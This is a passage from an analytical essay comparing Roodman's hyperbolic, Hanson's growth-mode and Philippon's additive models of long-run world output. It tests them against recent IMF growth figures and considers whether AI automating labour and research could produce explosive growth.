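| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

By 2019 the implied rate is 7.1%, more than twice the actual rate of about 3%. The 2047 date therefore depends on growth jumping straight back to the fitted curve and then accelerating. Without shocks, an economy with B = 0.55 explodes in about 25 years if it starts out growing at 7.1%, but in about 60 years if it starts at 3%. The lower rate would put the date near 2080, even if Roodman's estimate of the scale effect is exactly right.

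He also formally tested exponential growth against the data and decisively rejected it (p < 0.001). But the exponential model in that test sets s to zero, which leaves a single expected growth rate for the whole twelve thousand years. Hanson does not believe in a single rate either, so the test confirms that growth has sped up but does not show whether it did so continuously or through a sequence of modes.

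### Reading the infinity

Roodman does not expect infinite output. Following Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had studied similar curves, he argues that an infinity in a model marks the point where something the model left out starts to matter. He offers the projection as an "outside view", a forecast based on the long-run record that ignores the particulars of the present. He presents it alongside the conventional forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century.

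The equation omits the time inventions take to spread, so every gain feeds back into growth instantly. Accounting for this delay would keep output finite, but output could still become enormous. Roodman thinks AI could produce such a boom because machines that plan and act better than people would open up new kinds of production. He adds that a future measure of GWP might count the welfare of artificial minds. His estimates use only dates and output, so they cannot show whether AI will cause a boom.

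The same instability could also end in collapse. To illustrate this, Roodman changed how his simulated economy with several inputs treats natural resources. In the original version their quantity is fixed, which slows growth but does not stop the explosion. In the new version they replenish by 0.1% a year, while production uses them up in proportion to output. Resources build up slowly at first, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier. Then output grows so large that it depletes resources far faster than they recover. Output in this model is the product of all the inputs, so it falls as resources fall towards zero.

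Roodman chose the rates for illustration, and the simulation doesn't estimate how likely a collapse is. He uses it to answer the objection that accelerating growth must be a bad model because it leads to infinity. In the simulation, the same feedback produces a long acceleration and then a crash, without ever reaching infinity. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic, mainly because the simulated economy keeps using resources at the same rate per unit of output as they run out, whereas real people might change course.

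## Which model fits better, and what that changes about AI

Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to his 54 data points, and it did much worse than his own models. Its average error was 10%, compared with 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials and 1.7% for the CES version. It also reached infinity in 2004, four years after his data end.

Hanson's models have eight free parameters each and a hyperbola has three, so his would fit better even if they were wrong. But the extra parameters explain little of the gap in fit. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure that weighs fit against complexity, the penalty for five more parameters on 54 observations is about 20 points. If the errors were independent, reducing them from 10% to 1.8% would improve the score by about 185 points.

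The bigger problem is that the errors are not independent. Hanson traced most of them to fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring data points share much of the same error. A smooth hyperbola also fits badly after a shock, because the gap between output and the original curve grows. Take an economy with B = 0.55 that is 1,000 years from its explosion date. If a plague cuts output by 10%, growth slows and the explosion is delayed by 60 years. Sixty years before the original date, output is 72% below the original curve. In an exponential economy, the gap would still be 10%. Hanson's method counts the whole 72% as an error of the hyperbola, whereas Roodman's diffusion treats only the original 10% as a shock. The poor score therefore applies to a hyperbola without shocks, while Roodman's model includes them.

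A fair comparison would add shocks to both models and test which makes the same data more probable. Nobody seems to have published one. Roodman's likelihood test rejects only a single constant growth rate, which Hanson rejects too. In the discussion below *Phase transitions and AGI*, a critic proposed refitting both models at hundred-year intervals, scoring each on its forecast of the next century, and adding up the scores. He guessed that Roodman's model would score better.

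Ege Erdil, who wrote the essay in 2022, accepted that it might. He suggested a simpler model of growth modes with five parameters: one for how long modes last, two for the sizes of the jumps, one for yearly noise and one for the smoothness of transitions. But he wanted to score the models on a different question: if GWP took T years to double, how likely is it to grow more than eightfold in the next T years? This tests for jumps directly, but Erdil could count only two historical cases, and the critic accepted at most one.

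### Separate revolutions or noisy acceleration

No statistical test is decisive, so the argument depends on what happened in each era. Farming economies depend on land more than industrial ones do, so there is no obvious reason why one growth equation should cover both. Garfinkel concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this rise continued an older hyperbolic trend. He thought a one-off transition fit the evidence at least as well. Erdil added that industry arrived together with lower fertility, larger cities and less authoritarian government, which looked to him like a break.

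Even if the hyperbola is wrong, Hanson's steady modes need not be right. Garfinkel also considered eras in which growth slowed until a breakthrough revived it, and eras of irregular growth beneath a rough ceiling. He thought this last pattern was the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth.

In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano accepted in principle that growth could have jumped with farming, but not with industry. Early farmers produced some of their food and found the rest. If the food they produced grew steadily and the food they found did not, total growth would rise sharply once farming supplied a large share of the total. He found no mechanism for an industrial jump as convincing, because people offer too many different ones. He also objected that three exponentials are a terrible fit to the data after 1500, because growth kept rising throughout the period with the best records.

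Christiano fitted curves to simulated histories in which growth was continuous but noisy. Two spliced exponentials often fitted these histories well, even though the simulations contained no break. A good fit by separate modes is therefore weak evidence that they existed.

Erdil had more trouble with British history, citing estimates that Britain's economy grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, and by 2% a year from then until the early 20th century. Growth was closer to 1% around 1781 and did not exceed 3% until well into the 20th century. Even at 0.6% a year, an economy doubles in about 115 years, while other farming societies took a thousand years or more. If industry was a new mode, Britain seems to have been partway into it three centuries before the steam engine became important to the economy.

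Erdil dated the start of the transition to the early 17th century, partly because of a break in British income per head around that time. He later thought the Civil War might have caused the break, because total output showed none. He conceded that the figures fit a smoother model better and that the evidence was less clear than he had believed, but he still would not trust a hyperbola to estimate the chance of a sudden jump.

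Roodman conceded in his reply to Garfinkel that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic", because his model had failed to account for the Industrial Revolution as ordinary noise. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. His remaining objection was that he knew of no simple equation of motion that produces growth in episodes.

Roodman's paper shows why Hanson's sum of exponentials does not explain what starts each growth mode. The sum implies that every later mode already existed two million years ago, too small to notice. Taken literally, this is impossible, because an industrial mode that doubles every 15 years and takes the lead in 1903 would have produced less than one person's subsistence before about 1450.

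### A third reading: growth in constant steps

Between shocks, Hanson's modes grow at a steady rate and Roodman's economy accelerates. Recent work on productivity suggests that growth may instead slow between breaks. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. With its 1947 level set at 1, American TFP has risen by about 0.025 a year, so its growth rate fell from 2.5% at first to 1.25% once TFP had doubled, and to about 1% after 60 years. In the equation "growth rate = s × y^B", constant yearly increases correspond to B = −1.

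Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the idea with forecasts. They fitted an exponential model and a linear one to American data from 1947 to 1983, and only the exponential model overshot the following 36 years. They also compared forecasts for 23 countries. The linear model did better in most of them, though Philippon's earlier version of the paper had reported that it did better in all 23. The exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger.

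The American result is unlikely to be due to chance. Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of exponential growth, and the constant-step model outperformed the exponential one by as much as it had in the real data in only about 2% of them. The figure was about 4% among histories that happened to include a slowdown.

This evidence counts somewhat against the view that productivity in rich countries will accelerate on its own. It bears less directly on GWP, which also rises when population grows, firms add capital and poor countries catch up. Neither paper tests a hyperbola or a sequence of modes, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject every model with mild acceleration.

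To fit centuries of data, the additive model also needs jumps in the size of its steps. Philippon found that the steps grew larger around 1650 and 1830 in British output per head, and around 1930 in American TFP. The American step more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950, which neither the additive nor the exponential model predicted. Like Hanson's history, this one has distinct eras, but the growth rate falls within each. In Philippon's model, growth rates fall towards zero in the distant future only if no further break occurs.

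### What recent growth shows

Growth since Hanson and Roodman fitted their models is another check. On a smooth hyperbola, the growth rate equals 1 / (B × years left until the explosion). With B at 0.55 and an explosion in 2047, that gives about 6.5% for 2019 and 8.7% for 2026. Roodman's equation gives a slightly higher 7.1% for 2019, because the median date allows for shocks. Hanson's CES model gives 5.5% for 2020 and 5.7% for 2026. The growth rate in his sum-of-exponentials model is already close to its final value of 4.6%.

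The actual figure is much lower. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Growth has not been rising either. An earlier summary, NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth*, gives average growth as 3.7% for 2000–2019 and 3.4% for 2024–25.

The differences between the data series are too small to close the gap. The IMF's headline growth rate weights countries by purchasing power, as Maddison's dollar figures do, so it is a reasonable match for Roodman's data. Hanson's data include De Long's adjustment for new goods, which added about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth in the 20th century. Adding the same amount to the IMF figure gives 3.8%.

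| Model | Implied growth in 2026 | Comparable IMF figure |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth hyperbola ending in 2047 | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| Hanson's CES model | 5.7% | about 3.8% |
| Hanson's sum of exponentials | 4.6% | about 3.8% |

All three are too high, and the hyperbola is the furthest off. Its overestimate also grows every year that growth stays near 3%. With growth at that pace since 2019, Roodman's equation without shocks would put the explosion about 23 years away today. In 2019 it was 25 years away, so it is only two or three years closer after seven years.

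Seven years of 3% growth, when Roodman's equation implied about 7.5%, do not formally refute his model. Its typical shocks are now about 10% of output a year, so the miss is little more than one standard deviation. This does not count in the model's favor, because a model that allowed only realistic shocks would have clearly failed.

### What each model implies about AI

In Hanson's model, steady growth today is little evidence against AI causing a jump to a new steady rate. In Roodman's model, acceleration is already overdue, and AI would return growth to a path it left decades ago. Anyone who expects that return has to explain why the growth rate is still flat.

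Erdil worked out what the record of jumps implies about timing. He assumed that a mode is equally likely to end during any doubling, however long it has lasted. Hunting lasted about 8.9 doublings, farming about 7.5 and industry about 10 so far, which add up to 26.4. Under his assumptions, the chance that industry survives another d doublings is

(26.4 / (26.4 + d))²

This leaves a 14% chance of a jump within two doublings, or about 40 years at current growth. The chance reaches 50% only after about 11 doublings, which would take more than two centuries. Erdil reasoned that to raise the 14% to 50%, the evidence from AI would have to be about six times as likely if a jump were coming within two doublings as if it were not. In 2022 he judged that AI progress was much weaker evidence than that. The starting estimate has barely changed since then, but his judgement about AI is four years old and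 needs updating. He also put a 65% chance on AI being the cause of a jump if one came within a century or so.

The two forecasts differ less further out. Roodman argues that Hanson's pattern would also end in a singularity if it continued through a cascade of revolutions. Suppose each mode lasts eight doublings and grows 144 times faster than the last. With industry doubling every 6.3 years, its eight doublings take 50 years. The next mode lasts about four months and the one after that 21 hours. Even infinitely many modes would take a finite total time, as in a hyperbola. Hanson did not predict this, however. He thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite series of modes and asked only whether there might be one more.

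Garfinkel concluded that history gives less reason to expect a growth explosion than people had supposed. Christiano thought that discarding the unreliable premodern figures should mostly return people to what they believed before. He still favoured continuous acceleration because he considered it the simpler account.

### Replacing the missing workers

AI bears on both models most directly through labour. Davidson argued in his 2021 report that falling fertility broke the loop in which more output supports more people, who produce more ideas, which raise output further. If he is right, AI that could do human work would restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more machines.

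A reader of Davidson's report objected that population had grown enormously since 1880 without speeding up growth, so more minds might not help. Davidson answered that the extra researchers had only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If each 1% improvement in technology makes further improvements 3% harder, increasing the number of researchers by 3% a year produces only 1% annual technological growth. For growth to accelerate, research effort must grow by a rising percentage each year. The human population no longer grows that way, but a population of machines could if rising output were used to build more of them.

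Suppose, for example, that machines do all the work, the stock of machines is worth three years of output, the economy invests a quarter of its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. Growth is then 0.25 / 3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11.7%. A second doubling raises it to 28%, close to the 30% that economists often use to define explosive growth. If production still needed human workers and their supply were fixed, the same investment would run into diminishing returns.

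Growth may then level off, as in Hanson's machine-intelligence model, or keep accelerating, depending on whether machines also do the research. We cannot tell from the long-run record which will happen, because no past economy had machines that could replace researchers.

Bottlenecks could prevent either outcome. Some tasks may still need people, and output may depend on those tasks however cheap the others become. The CES formula represents this when its power is negative. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the economy's tasks, people keep the rest, and the power is −1. Even unlimited machine output can then raise total output only tenfold, or twofold if AI takes over half the tasks.

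Growth could still be explosive for a while before the economy reaches these ceilings. At 30% a year, a tenfold rise takes almost nine years and a doubling takes less than three. Automating more tasks would raise the ceiling again. These bottlenecks therefore limit how long explosive growth lasts more than whether it can begin. But if firms need years to reorganise around AI, the same gain might take so long that growth never reaches 30%.

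In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano sketched how growth could start to accelerate gradually. An automated sector that doubles every year or two would add about five percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy, and about ten points a year or two later. He thought the real change would probably be slower because sectors depend on each other.

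The additive findings suggest a much smaller effect. If AI tripled the amount added to productivity each year, as the technologies of the 1930s did, American TFP growth would rise from about 1% to 3% and then start to fall. That would be the largest improvement in living memory, but still only a tenth of the threshold for explosive growth. Electricity never replaced researchers, so the comparison is a good guide only if AI doesn't either.

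World growth figures do not yet help distinguish between these possibilities. According to a report on the IMF's October forecast in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (后, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*), AI has so far boosted demand through investment in hardware and infrastructure, and any lasting gain in productivity remains to be seen.
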